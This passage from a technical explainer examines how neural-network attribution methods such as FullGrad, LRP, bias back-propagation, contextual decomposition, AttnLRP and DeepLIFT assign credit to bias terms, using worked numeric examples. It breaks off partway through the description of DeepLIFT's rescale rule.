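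The network from the first section, with output ReLU(x + 2) + 2·ReLU(3x − 6) + 1, gives a quick check:

| | Share at x = 1 | Share at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| Bias 2 of the first neuron | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Bias −6 of the second neuron | −6 × 0 = 0 | −6 × 2 = −12 |
| Bias 1 of the output | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total, equal to the output | 4 | 12 |

The bias shares add up to the local intercepts found earlier, 3 and −9. The scaling property also holds. Doubling x from 3 to 6 and doubling all three biases doubles the output from 12 to 24, while doubling x alone raises it to 33.

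*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* reaches the same formula without the extra inputs, by multiplying out the layers as in the first section. This derivation shows that the shares describe the linear function that holds near the given input, so they may not predict the effect of removing a bias. At x = 3, setting the −6 to zero raises the output by 12, as its share of −12 suggests. At x = 1, its share is 0 because the second neuron is inactive. But the bias keeps that neuron inactive, and removing the bias would raise the output from 4 to 10. The removal test that justified the bias's share in the linear model therefore works in a deep network only while the same neurons stay active. Gradient × input has the same limitation for pixels.

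### Why D numbers are too few

Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that no heatmap can replace the longer list. They prove that a heatmap for a piecewise-linear function cannot, in general, have two properties that both seem reasonable to require.

Srinivas and Fleuret call a heatmap S(x) complete if some function φ recovers the output from the heatmap and the input, φ(S(x), x) = f(x), with the same φ for every f and every x. This is broader than requiring the attributions to add up to the output, since addition is only one possible φ. A reviewer of their paper objected that any heatmap would count as complete if φ computed f(x) and ignored the heatmap. The published definition excludes this because φ must be the same for all functions and must use the heatmap.

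The other property is weak dependence on inputs. A heatmap has this property if, in each region where the network equals a single linear function w·x + b, it depends only on w and b, as the gradient does. The motivation is that every input in the region goes through the same linear function, so the relative importance of the pixels should not change there.

The proof uses the fact that a linear piece has D + 1 parameters, while a heatmap has only D numbers. Under weak dependence the parameters determine the heatmap, so two different linear pieces must share the same heatmap. Completeness then requires φ to return w·x + b for one piece and w′·x + b′ for the other, given the same heatmap and x. φ can do this throughout a region only if the two pieces are identical, which they are not. For example, with one input, the functions 2x + 3 and 2x + 5 both have a gradient of 2, so knowing the gradient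 and that the input is 1 is not enough to tell whether the output is 5 or 7.

The result holds if the heatmap varies continuously with the weights and biases, an assumption that the counting step needs but Srinivas and Fleuret leave unstated. Without it, D numbers would in principle be enough, because one can pack two numbers into one without loss, for instance by alternating their digits. Such a heatmap would be useless, since a tiny change in a weight could change it completely.

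It extends to methods that explain the difference from a reference input, as one can see with integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that has jumps, and a reviewer asked for a continuous one. A small ReLU network will do:

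f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 2x₂

With an all-zero reference input, integrated gradients assigns 3 to x₁ and 4 to x₂ at the point (2, 2), but 9 and 8 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses even though f equals 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 at both points. The full-gradient shares are 6 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and −3 for the bias at (2, 2), and 12, 8 and −3 at (4, 4). Integrated gradients instead subtracts the bias's 3 from x₁'s share, which removes a larger fraction of that share when x₁ is small.

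Srinivas and Fleuret find such reversals counterintuitive, because the output is more sensitive to x₁ at both points. One could answer that the deduction is fair, since only x₁ has to exceed a threshold. Sarpong and Commey think that which of two conflicting methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. Listing the biases separately makes this particular choice unnecessary, because the list satisfies both properties. The gradient and the bias-gradients are constant within each region, and together with x they recover the output.

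However, one of the reviewers doubted whether weak dependence was desirable at all, because it allows the explanation to jump when the input crosses from one region into the next. In the network with two hidden neurons, the second neuron starts to fire at x = 2. Between x = 1.99 and x = 2.01, the output rises only from 4.99 to 5.07, but the input's share jumps from 1.99 to 14.07 and the biases' combined share falls from 3 to −9. The shares add up to the output in both cases, but a reader who compared the two explanations would suspect a large change in the network's behaviour where there is hardly any.

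The proof is also a weaker argument for giving each bias its own share than it may appear. A heatmap lacks only one number, the local intercept, and the gradient and intercept together already have both properties. Splitting the intercept into F shares therefore needs another justification, such as showing where in the network the constant comes from. It especially needs one because the shares can change when somebody rewrites the network without altering what it computes.

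### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues criticize gradient attribution using a function that can be written f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x), with a = b = 1. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient gives x zero attribution at x = 2. They took this as a reason to measure from a reference input. Srinivas and Fleuret instead assign the output to the biases, so a gets 1, b gets 0, and x still gets 0.

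They prefer this because an attribution to x would depend on the choice of reference input, whereas the shares of a and b do not. With x = 0 as the reference, the input accounts for the full increase of 1, but with x = 3 it accounts for nothing, because the output at x = 3 is also 1.

The shares at other points show what the answer leaves out:

| x | Output | Share of x | Share of a | Share of b |
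|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises by 1, yet the share of x is zero at both ends. The whole increase appears in the share of b, which goes from −1 to 0, because the larger x turned off the neuron that had been cancelling a. So "the output is 1 because of a" correctly describes the sum at x = 2, but it leaves out that the sum would be different if x were small. A reader has to compare several explanations to find that out.

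Listing the biases has a clear advantage in a common sanity check, in which researchers replace a network's parameters with random values and see whether the explanation changes. In the network w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, changing b₁ never affects the gradient, and changing b₀ affects it only if the change switches the neuron on or off. An explanation based on the gradient alone can therefore stay the same while the output changes. The full list must change whenever the output does, because its shares add up to the output.

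### Implicit biases

The formula covers a real network only if the list contains all of the network's constants. The batch normalization step described earlier halves a pre-activation and subtracts 2.5, but its stored shift is 0, so a program that collected only bias parameters would give it a share of zero. If the score rises by 3 for each increase of 1 in the step's output, the true share is −2.5 × 3 = −7.5. Srinivas and Fleuret include these constants in b. They observe that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones, so leaving out the implicit ones could lose most of the bias's share.

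They also add to the list the implicit bias of each smooth nonlinearity σ, which is the intercept of its tangent:

b_σ = σ(z) − σ′(z) · z

The intercept of an activation function's tangent line varies with the input, unlike a stored bias. For the sigmoid it is 0.5 at z = 0 but about 0.67 at z = 2. Srinivas and Fleuret then define an implicit bias as any quantity that the input gradient does not account for. This makes the shares add up by definition, because any remainder counts as a bias. For ReLU networks, by contrast, completeness was a theorem about constants that exist independently of the explanation.

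In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) call a function FullGrad-complete if the formula holds with its actual bias parameters and no extra term. They prove that linear layers, convolutions, pooling and batch normalization in a trained network have this property, counting the whole constant β − γμ/σ as the bias for batch normalization. They also prove that stacking such layers or adding a shortcut around them preserves the property. Several standard parts of a transformer do not have it.

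The scaling argument explains why. If two functions each grow k-fold when all inputs and biases are multiplied by k, their product grows k²-fold. If k is 1 + ε and ε is small, k² is about 1 + 2ε, so the product's shares add up to twice the output. Such products occur in gated layers, which multiply two branches of the network. The quotient of two such functions does not grow at all, so its shares add up to zero. Layer normalization behaves in nearly the same way as a quotient. It turns the values 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and it also turns 2 and 6 into −1 and 1. Mehri and colleagues prove that gradient × input for this step, without its learned scale and shift, approaches zero as the stabilizing constant approaches zero. Under the broad definition of an implicit bias, practically the whole output of the step would then be a bias, and the values going into it would get almost no credit.

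Mehri and colleagues avoid this conclusion by changing the backward pass. When they compute gradients, they hold constant the divisor in layer normalization and the attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text or image draws on the others. Where two branches are multiplied together, each passes back half of its usual gradient. The shares of the inputs and the stored biases then add up to the output again. But the method loses one attraction of the original formula, because the gradients are no longer those of the function the network computes.

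### From bias shares to a heatmap

A network can have thousands of biases, and few people would read a list of their shares. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret display most of these shares as a picture. A convolutional filter applies the same weights and the same bias at every position of the image, but the bias's share varies with position because the derivative of the score with respect to the pre-activation varies. Suppose a filter has a bias of 2 and covers three positions, where these derivatives are 0, 1.5 and −0.5. Multiplying the bias by each derivative gives shares of 0, 3 and −1, which can be laid out as a map of the image.

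The pre-activation at each position depends on a small window of the layer below. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore treat a bias share as a measure of how important a group of pixels is, such as those in a bicycle wheel, where no single pixel matters much. In an example from VGG16, no single layer's map outlines the object well, but the combined map does.

The combined map is the FullGrad heatmap. For each filter in each convolutional layer, Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute values of the bias shares, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the map to the size of the image. They process gradient × input in the same way and add everything up:

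S(x) = ψ(gradient × input) + Σ ψ(bias shares of one filter)

where ψ stands for the three processing steps and the sum runs over all the filters. Without ψ, and with the fully connected layers included, the total over all positions would be exactly the output.

The rescaling discards the sizes of the shares. Add a second filter to the example, with much smaller shares:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
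|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, first filter | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Shares, second filter | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sum of the shares | 0.03 | 3 | −0.99 |
| First filter after rescaling | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Second filter after rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Position 1 becomes as bright as position 2, although its total share is a hundredth as large. The drawing stage therefore inflates small contributions, which the method was designed to stop biases from doing. Srinivas and Fleuret report that adding the maps this way gives the sharpest pictures, because each filter's map can "vote independently" on the importance of a location.

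Taking absolute values removes the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Keeping the signs can also mislead, as a reviewer showed with the function 10 − ReLU(b − x). If b is 5 and x is 1, the output of 6 consists of 1 from x, −5 from b and 10 from the constant. Drawing the −5 at x's position would give a total of −4 there, so x would look like evidence against the class, even though increasing x increases the score. Srinivas and Fleuret found that keeping the signs helped in one of their tests and hurt in others, and they advise choosing the processing to suit the application.

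Fully connected layers have no positions, so FullGrad leaves their biases out. Wang and colleagues count both this omission and the enlargement of the maps as departures from the theory. They add that it was not known how to adapt the method to tabular data or text. The enlargement also blurs the result. According to *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, methods that enlarge maps from intermediate layers miss details such as texture and edges. Srinivas and Fleuret stress that FullGrad is an approximation and that their impossibility result applies to it, as it does to every other heatmap. FullGrad still did better than the methods they compared it with in their main tests on photographs.

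### An answer about parameters

Most people who ask for an explanation want to know about the input. A clinician studying a patient's stride can use "ankle extension late in the stance phase" but not "the bias of neuron 212". One reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper objected that most uses that came to mind seemed to need explanations at the level of the input. The reviewer added that a list of every neuron's activation would also be an explanation of sorts, though not a useful one, and placed the full-gradient list somewhere between that and a heatmap. Sarpong and Commey define attribution as dividing a prediction among the input features, which leaves no share for a bias.

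The reply is that the answer is about parameters because the score came from parameters. If the pixels contribute 0.1 to a score of 10 and a bias contributes 9.9, the correct answer to which pixels produced the score is "mostly none of them". A heatmap that assigns all 10 to the pixels is easier to use, but a clinician who acts on it may be acting on a contribution of 0.06. Readers would not have to go through thousands of shares, because one line beneath a gradient × input heatmap, such as "pixels 0.1, biases 9.9", would be enough to warn them.

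This reply is convincing for the courier's bill, where the basic charge is the same for every delivery. It is less convincing for a deep network, where the input determines which neurons fire and therefore which biases reach the output. At x = 2 in the saturation example, the bias a supplies the entire output, but only because x is large enough to turn off the neuron that would otherwise cancel it. The list of shares at x = 2 shows what the output is made up of, but it gives x a share of zero even though x is the reason the output is 1 when it could have been 0.

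## Giving the bias's share to the inputs

The best argument for dividing a bias's share among the inputs is that the inputs help to decide which hidden biases reach the output. This makes a hidden bias more like a courier's surcharge for Sunday deliveries than the basic charge. The courier sets the surcharge, but the customer incurs it by choosing Sunday, so a useful bill lists it under the choice of day.

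Users may also want amounts that add up to the score. Koenen applies LRP to a network that estimates whether a skin lesion is malignant from a photograph and ten values encoding the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion. For a 65-year-old woman, the network gives a probability of 87.82%. A doctor might ask how much of the score came from the photograph and how much from her age. The attributions give only a partial answer, because the biases absorb some of the relevance and the rest does not add up to the score. Distributing the absorbed relevance among the inputs would fix this, if there were a good way to decide how much each input should get.

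### Proportional and equal shares

For the neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 and a bias of 9.9, dividing the bias in proportion to the contributions adds 5.94 to the first input and 3.96 to the second, so they end with 6 and 4. LRP does this when its total leaves out the bias. Dividing the bias equally adds 4.95 to each, so they end with 5.01 and 4.99. Both results add up to 10, but the first input gets 50% more credit than the second under the proportional split and almost the same credit under the equal one.

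Bach and colleagues divide the bias equally in their introductory example, a classifier that transforms each of its V inputs separately and adds the weighted results to a bias b. Each input receives its own contribution plus b/V. They contrast this with a formula that divides the whole output in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions, which would give our two inputs 6 and 4. They object that this formula gives every input's share the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it. They use the two formulas to show that different attributions can satisfy conservation, and that satisfying it doesn't guarantee a meaningful attribution.

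In a single linear classifier, adding b/V to every input does little harm because it leaves their ranking unchanged. In a network, each neuron has its own bias and its own set of inputs, so the amounts differ and the ranking can change. In the earlier example, neuron A receives 0.1 from pixel 1 and has a bias of 9.9, while neuron B receives 5 from pixel 2 and has no bias. Pixel 1 is neuron A's only input, so equal division also gives it the whole 9.9, and it again outranks pixel 2 by 10 to 5.

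Equal division also credits inputs that are zero. When both inputs to the neuron with a bias of +4 are zero, the neuron outputs 4, and equal division gives each input 2. Proportional division is undefined in this case because it would divide by zero.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, make equal division an option in LRP. Their networks read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. For a neuron j with N inputs, the rule is

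Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + (ε · sign(zⱼ) + δ · bⱼ)/N) / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ includes the bias. Setting δ to 1 divides the bias's share equally and conserves relevance exactly. Setting it to 0 leaves that share with the bias. With their stabilizer of 0.001, our two inputs receive 5.01 and 4.99 in the first case and 0.0605 and 0.0405 in the second, where the small excess over 0.06 and 0.04 comes from dividing the stabilizer's share equally as well. Arras and colleagues use δ = 0 by default.

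These networks also contain gates, neurons with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. Arras and colleagues give the signal all the relevance of the product and the gate none, reasoning that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. The gate's bias therefore has no share of relevance to divide among the inputs, whatever the value of δ. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes a variant that splits the relevance in proportion to the values of the signal and the gate. If the signal is 0.5 and the gate's pre-activation is zero, the gate also outputs 0.5 and receives half the relevance under this variant, although its output comes only from the sigmoid's constant value at zero.

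### Bias back-propagation

*Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) introduces bias back-propagation, a separate algorithm for dividing the local intercept among the inputs. Gradient × input attributes the rest of the output. Bias back-propagation therefore produces a second heatmap, which one can view separately or add to the gradient × input heatmap.

The algorithm first runs the network on the input to find out which neurons fire. It then starts at the output with the output's bias and works backwards. At each layer it does two things:

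1. It divides the amount held by each neuron among the neurons that feed into it, using fractions that sum to 1.
2. It adds to each of those lower neurons the neuron's own bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias.

The first step redistributes amounts without changing their total. The second adds each bias's share in the full-gradient decomposition. By the time the algorithm reaches the inputs, it has added every bias's share once, so the total is the local intercept. This holds for any fractions that sum to 1, so completeness is no basis for choosing among the three division rules that Wang, Zhou and Bilmes offer.

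Their first rule treats the bias as compensation. If a neuron's bias is negative, they reason, its positive contributions must have been larger than desirable, so those inputs should bear more of the negative bias. If the bias is positive, the most negative contributions should receive more of it. For a neuron with contributions c₁, c₂, …, input q gets the fraction

αq = exp(s_q/T) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ/T), where s_q = −sign(b) · c_q

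The sum covers only inputs with nonzero contributions, so inactive neurons get no share of the bias. T, a setting called the temperature, is 1 in all the experiments. The other two rules base the fractions on how much each input contributes to the gradient part.

Applied to the four neurons from the discussion of rescaling, with each input's own contribution added in, the rules give these attributions:

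| Contributions | Bias | In proportion | Equally | Bias back-propagation, first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.04 | 9.9 | 6 and 4 | 5.01 and 4.99 | 4.96 and 5.04 |
| 0.06 and −0.05 | 9.99 | 60 and −50 | 5.055 and 4.945 | 4.78 and 5.22 |
| −2 and −3 | 15 | 4 and 6 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 2.03 and 7.97 |
| 6 and 4 | −9.9 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 1.05 and −0.95 | −2.72 and 2.82 |

The top-ranked input differs between columns in every row. In the last row, bias back-propagation makes the input that contributed 6 look like evidence against the score, and equal division does the same to the input that contributed 4.

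To justify the first rule, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes suggest thinking of large positive contributions as the cause of a negative bias. This is hard to accept for a trained network, because training fixed the bias before the network received this input, and the bias would be the same if the contributions were tiny. One could defend the rule as a summary of what the bias did to typical inputs during training, but the formula uses only the present input.

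The rule can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by 100 and dividing the weight on its output by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. In our first neuron, the contributions become 6 and 4 and the bias becomes 990, and the final attributions change from 4.96 and 5.04 to 1.24 and 8.76. Proportional and equal division give the same attributions before and after the rescaling.

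In the saturation example, the first rule fails at x = 2. The only hidden neuron is inactive there, so the rule has no active neuron to which it can assign the output's bias of 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. In a larger network, other neurons would nearly always be active, and the rule would assign the 1 to them whether or not they helped keep this neuron inactive.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes were motivated by the finding that the intercepts alone carry a good deal of information about the class. Their heatmaps partly support this. For a photograph of a brambling, a small bird, bias back-propagation highlights the head and wings more strongly than the gradient does. For a fireguard, it highlights the fire as well as the guard. When they set the biases of an image network's lower layers to zero before dividing the rest, the first rule concentrated on parts such as an animal's head, while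 the other two followed contours. Keeping the lower layers' biases made the maps noisier but showed the objects' shapes most completely.

They describe the bias maps as complementary to the gradient. On ImageNet photographs, 55.2% to 59.4% of the top tenth of pixels in the bias maps, depending on the division rule, were not among those highlighted by the gradient. On STL-10, another image dataset, the figures were 43.9% to 50.5%. Two unrelated maps would differ on about 90% of their top tenths, so the bias maps share much with the gradient. This is unsurprising, since the derivatives determine each bias's share. The pixels highlighted only by the bias maps could reflect either information missing from the gradient or an effect of the division rule.

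One of their experiments tests the maps against the network's behaviour. They take an image of a handwritten digit, mask the pixels whose attributions favour that digit over another, and measure how far the network's scores shift towards the other digit. The bias maps did about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input, so the maps depend on the class in a useful way. But all three rules passed, even though they divide the same biases differently.

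### Separating positive and negative contributions

Another family of LRP rules sorts contributions by sign before dividing. Writing z⁺ for z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and z⁻ for z if it is negative and 0 otherwise, the αβ rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ + bⱼ⁺) + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻ + bⱼ⁻)) · Rⱼ

with α + β = 1. The bias joins the contributions that have its own sign. In the common version with α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive ones count, and this treats positive and negative biases quite differently. A bias of 9.9 joins contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 in a total of 10, so the inputs receive 0.06 and 0.04 and the bias keeps the rest. A bias of −9.9 drops out of the calculation. Inputs that contribute 6 and 4 then divide the neuron's whole relevance of 0.1 and receive 0.06 and 0.04. The rule thus charges inputs for a negative bias, but does not credit them with a positive one.

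A justification for this comes from Taylor's formula, which approximates a function at x from its value and slopes at another point x₀:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

The term f(x₀) belongs to no input. Bach and colleagues remove it by choosing x₀ to be a root, a point where f is zero. They regard the classifier as most uncertain at such a point, since a positive output means that an object is present and a negative output means that it is absent. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the idea to each neuron separately. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* notes that one can interpret several LRP rules, including the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, as results of such a decomposition.

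The neuron with contributions of 6 and 4 and a bias of −9.9 has a root close by. Shrinking both inputs by 1% reduces the contributions to 5.94 and 3.96, which brings the pre-activation to zero. The inputs' attributions are the decreases in their contributions, 0.06 and 0.04. If a neuron also has negative contributions, the αβ rule corresponds to shrinking only the inputs whose contributions are positive.

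With zero or negative biases this always works, because a ReLU neuron with such a bias outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, so a firing neuron's output must reach zero at or before that point. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore assumes that biases are not positive. A neuron with a bias of 9.9 and contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 still outputs 9.9 when both inputs are zero. Reaching a root along the same line requires continuing past zero until each input is −99 times its actual value, where the contributions are −5.94 and −3.96. The contributions have then changed by 6 and 4.

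So the magnified attributions explain how the neuron differs from that distant point, but the point may not exist. If the neuron's inputs are the outputs of other ReLUs, they cannot be negative, so no image could produce a point with negative values. Ordinary training does not prevent biases from being positive.

Ignoring one sign may also make an explanation insensitive to later layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and LRP, and found that the explanations of all but DeepLIFT were independent of the parameters of later layers. Such explanations cannot reflect the biases in those layers, however their rules treat them.

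### Dividing biases in language models

Contextual decomposition goes further than these rules in tracing how a bias combines with particular inputs. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it for the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. At each word, an LSTM updates its memory c by

c_new = f · c_old + i · g

where f is a gate that controls how much of the old memory stays, g is the new content, and i is a gate that controls how much of g enters. Each of f, i and g applies a nonlinearity to a sum of terms from the current word, from earlier words and from its own bias.

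The method splits the memory into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else. It writes each gate as a sum of shares, including one for the bias, and then multiplies out the products. A product of a bias and a phrase term counts towards the phrase, while a product of a bias and a term from outside the phrase, or of two biases, counts towards the rest. For example, if the bias of the input gate lets the word "favorite" through, "favorite" gets the credit. This is a sensible way to apply the argument about the Sunday surcharge, because it links each bias to the content that passed through the gate.

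Splitting the gates into shares is less straightforward, because the shares depend on the order in which the terms are added. If a tanh receives 1 from a word and 1 from a bias, its output is 0.964. Adding the bias first credits the bias with 0.762 and leaves 0.202 for the word, because the curve flattens. Adding the word first reverses these numbers, and averaging over both orders gives each 0.482. Murdoch and colleagues average over orders for the other terms but always put the bias first because they saw better results that way, though they give no figures. In this example, putting the bias first gives the word less than half the credit it would get from averaging.

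They tested the whole method on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. On movie reviews, its scores for single words had a 0.76 correlation with the coefficients of a simpler linear model, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On restaurant and business reviews, the correlation was 0.52, and the other methods ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. The method also scored "my favorite" as positive within the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", which the other methods did not. These results support the method as a whole, but they cannot show whether it assigns the biases correctly.

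*Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) lets the analyst vary that assignment. It calls the biases "intercepts" and counts 15 kinds of product between the current input, the phrase, the rest and the intercepts. Murdoch and colleagues assign five of these to the phrase and ten to the rest. Using a more general version of the method, the study finds that a language model assigns number and gender partly by default. If a model's constants favour singular verbs, it can predict "walks" without evidence from the subject, but it needs a plural noun to overcome that default and predict "walk". An explanation that divides those constants among the words would credit the subject for a verb form that the model would have chosen anyway. Attributing the score mostly to a bias is informative here because it describes how the model behaves when the words provide little evidence.

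### The constant left over from softmax

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, raise the same problem with constants that are not stored parameters. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extend LRP to transformers by replacing each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation. Like a tangent line, each approximation generally has an intercept, which they treat as an extra neuron that absorbs relevance. They follow Bach and colleagues' treatment of biases in counting that relevance as preserved, although none of it reaches earlier layers.

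The hardest case is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. If all N scores are zero, each weight is 1/N, and Achtibat and colleagues compare this value to a bias. Linearizing at the actual scores gives the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where xᵢ is a score, sᵢ its attention weight and Rᵢ′ the relevance of that weight. Scores of 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second none, the first score receives 0.27, the second receives 0, and the leftover constant absorbs 0.73.

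Earlier versions of LRP for transformers avoided this loss. Some divided the constant's share equally among the scores, and others passed each weight's relevance to the corresponding score. Achtibat and colleagues show that both can fail one step later, because a score of exactly zero can receive relevance, and the next rule divides that relevance by the score plus a tiny stabilizer. With a relevance of 0.5 and a stabilizer of 0.000001, the quotient is 500,000. A third option is to leave the constant out of the total, but this can reverse signs, as it did for the neuron with contributions of −2 and −3.

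They illustrate the failure with a model answering a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. With equal division or direct passing, the relevances reached about ±10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like noise. When the constant absorbed its share, the relevances lay between −4 and 4 and the correct token stood out most. A method that treats the attention weights as fixed also kept the relevances within that range, but concentrated them on the marker at the start of the text. This is a single example from the developers of one of the methods, but the division by nearly zero that causes the huge values follows from the formulas.

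Achtibat and colleagues let a constant absorb relevance only when the operation gives a nonzero output for zero inputs. Softmax meets this condition, but normalization and products do not. They therefore pass relevance straight through layer normalization, where the constant would otherwise take nearly all of it. For a product such as 2 × 3, gradient × input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, which leaves a constant of −6. They divide this constant equally between the factors, so each gets 3. The criterion is reasonable, since a constant that remains when there is no input is more plausibly a bias. But it means that, within one heatmap, some constants absorb relevance while others are divided among the inputs.

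### What software does

A user who runs LRP through a software package gets that package's treatment of biases. For Koenen's one-input network, the αβ rule with α = 1 gave the input a relevance of 0.75 in innsight and 1 in innvestigate 2.0.2. With α = 2, the relevances were 1.5 and 2.

The difference can be far larger than a third. If Koenen's explanation is right, innvestigate adds a negative bias to the total of the positive contributions. For contributions of 6 and 4 and a bias of −9.9, that total would be 0.1 instead of 10. The inputs would then receive 6 and 4, whereas innsight gives them 0.06 and 0.04.

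Koenen also compared the packages on 1,600 small, untrained networks with random weights. The large differences between innsight and innvestigate under the αβ rule occurred only in networks with biases. For the basic and stabilized rules, innsight matched two Python packages, Captum and Zennit, to within a millionth. Since innsight's basic rule includes the bias in its total, Captum's and Zennit's must have included it too in the versions he tested. Zennit also agreed with innsight under the αβ rule, which Captum didn't offer.

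Agreement on how to treat stored biases does not determine how implicit ones are treated. In August 2023, a Zennit developer reported that the package lost the relevance of batch normalization biases when rewriting a network into a form its rules can handle, and the project labelled this a bug. Users can check their version of a package with a single neuron that has a weight of 1, a bias of 0.25 and an input of 1, and so outputs 1.25. If the package credits the input with 1.25 rather than 1, it has included the bias's share.

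### Which inputs let the bias through?

The argument for dividing a bias's share among the inputs was that the inputs activate the neuron and so allow its bias to affect the output. This is barely true of the neuron with a bias of 9.9, which fires even when both inputs are zero. At most, the inputs did not stop it from firing. When a neuron's output is large mainly because of its bias, the bias alone is generally enough to activate it, so the argument is weakest for the neurons with the most magnification.

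The argument is stronger when a later neuron decides whether the bias gets through. Take neurons A and B again, with outputs of 10 and 5, and feed both into a ReLU with a bias of −12. The score is 10 + 5 − 12 = 3. Without pixel 2, the sum would be −2 and the score 0, so pixel 2 is what lets neuron A's bias of 9.9 reach the score. If any pixel deserves credit for that bias, it is pixel 2. The rules give the following:

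| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Left with the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing biases in proportion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing biases equally | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bias back-propagation, first rule, plus gradient × input | −1.92 | 4.92 | 0 |
| αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Separate shares for the biases | 0.1 | 5 | −2.1 |
| Drop in the score when the pixel is set to zero | 0.1 | 3 | – |

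Proportional and equal division both favour pixel 1, which hardly affects the score, and equal division also treats pixel 2 as lowering the score. Both methods make these errors because they give neuron A's bias to neuron A's own inputs, while the input that let the bias through enters the network elsewhere. Bias back-propagation ranks pixel 2 first, but only because it assigns most of the −12 to neuron A, the larger contributor. Like the other two methods, it passes neuron A's 9.9 to pixel 1.

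The network adds the bias of −12 once and never divides it among the inputs, so nothing it computes can show which division is correct. We can still measure the effect of removing pixel 2 by running the network again with that pixel set to zero, which lowers the score from 3 to 0.

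## Explaining only the difference from a reference input

Measuring the effect of removing pixel 2 didn't require assigning each bias to an input, because the network had the same biases with and without the pixel. Methods with a reference input apply this kind of comparison to the whole input. They run the network on the actual input and on a reference, such as a black image, and explain only the difference between the two outputs.

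The argument for explaining only the difference is that people who ask why something is large usually mean "why is it larger than usual?" Suppose a customer normally pays a courier 7 for a 1-kilometre delivery and today pays 11 for a 3-kilometre one. Both bills include the basic charge of 5, so it explains none of the extra 4. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly say that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

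A neuron's bias drops out of such a comparison in the same way. If x′ is the reference input, the change in the pre-activation is

Δz = (Σ xᵢwᵢ + b) − (Σ xᵢ′wᵢ + b) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)

If the reference input is all zeros, the neuron with a bias of 9.9 and contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 outputs 9.9 for the reference and 10 for the actual input. The difference is 0.1, so the inputs get 0.06 and 0.04. The remaining 9.9 is the reference output, which the explanation doesn't attribute to the inputs. The attributions are complete relative to the reference because they add up to the whole difference, and neither input is credited with more than it contributed.

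### DeepLIFT and its rescale rule

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, carry this comparison through a whole network. Their method, DeepLIFT, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the reference and on the actual input, and record every neuron's pre-activation and output both times.
2. For each weighted sum, credit every input with its weight times its change. The bias cancels here.
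3. At each nonlinearity, compute the multiplier Δy/Δz, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its pre-activation. This is the rescale rule.
4. Multiply the weights and multipliers along each path from an input to the output, add up the paths, and multiply the total by the input's own change.

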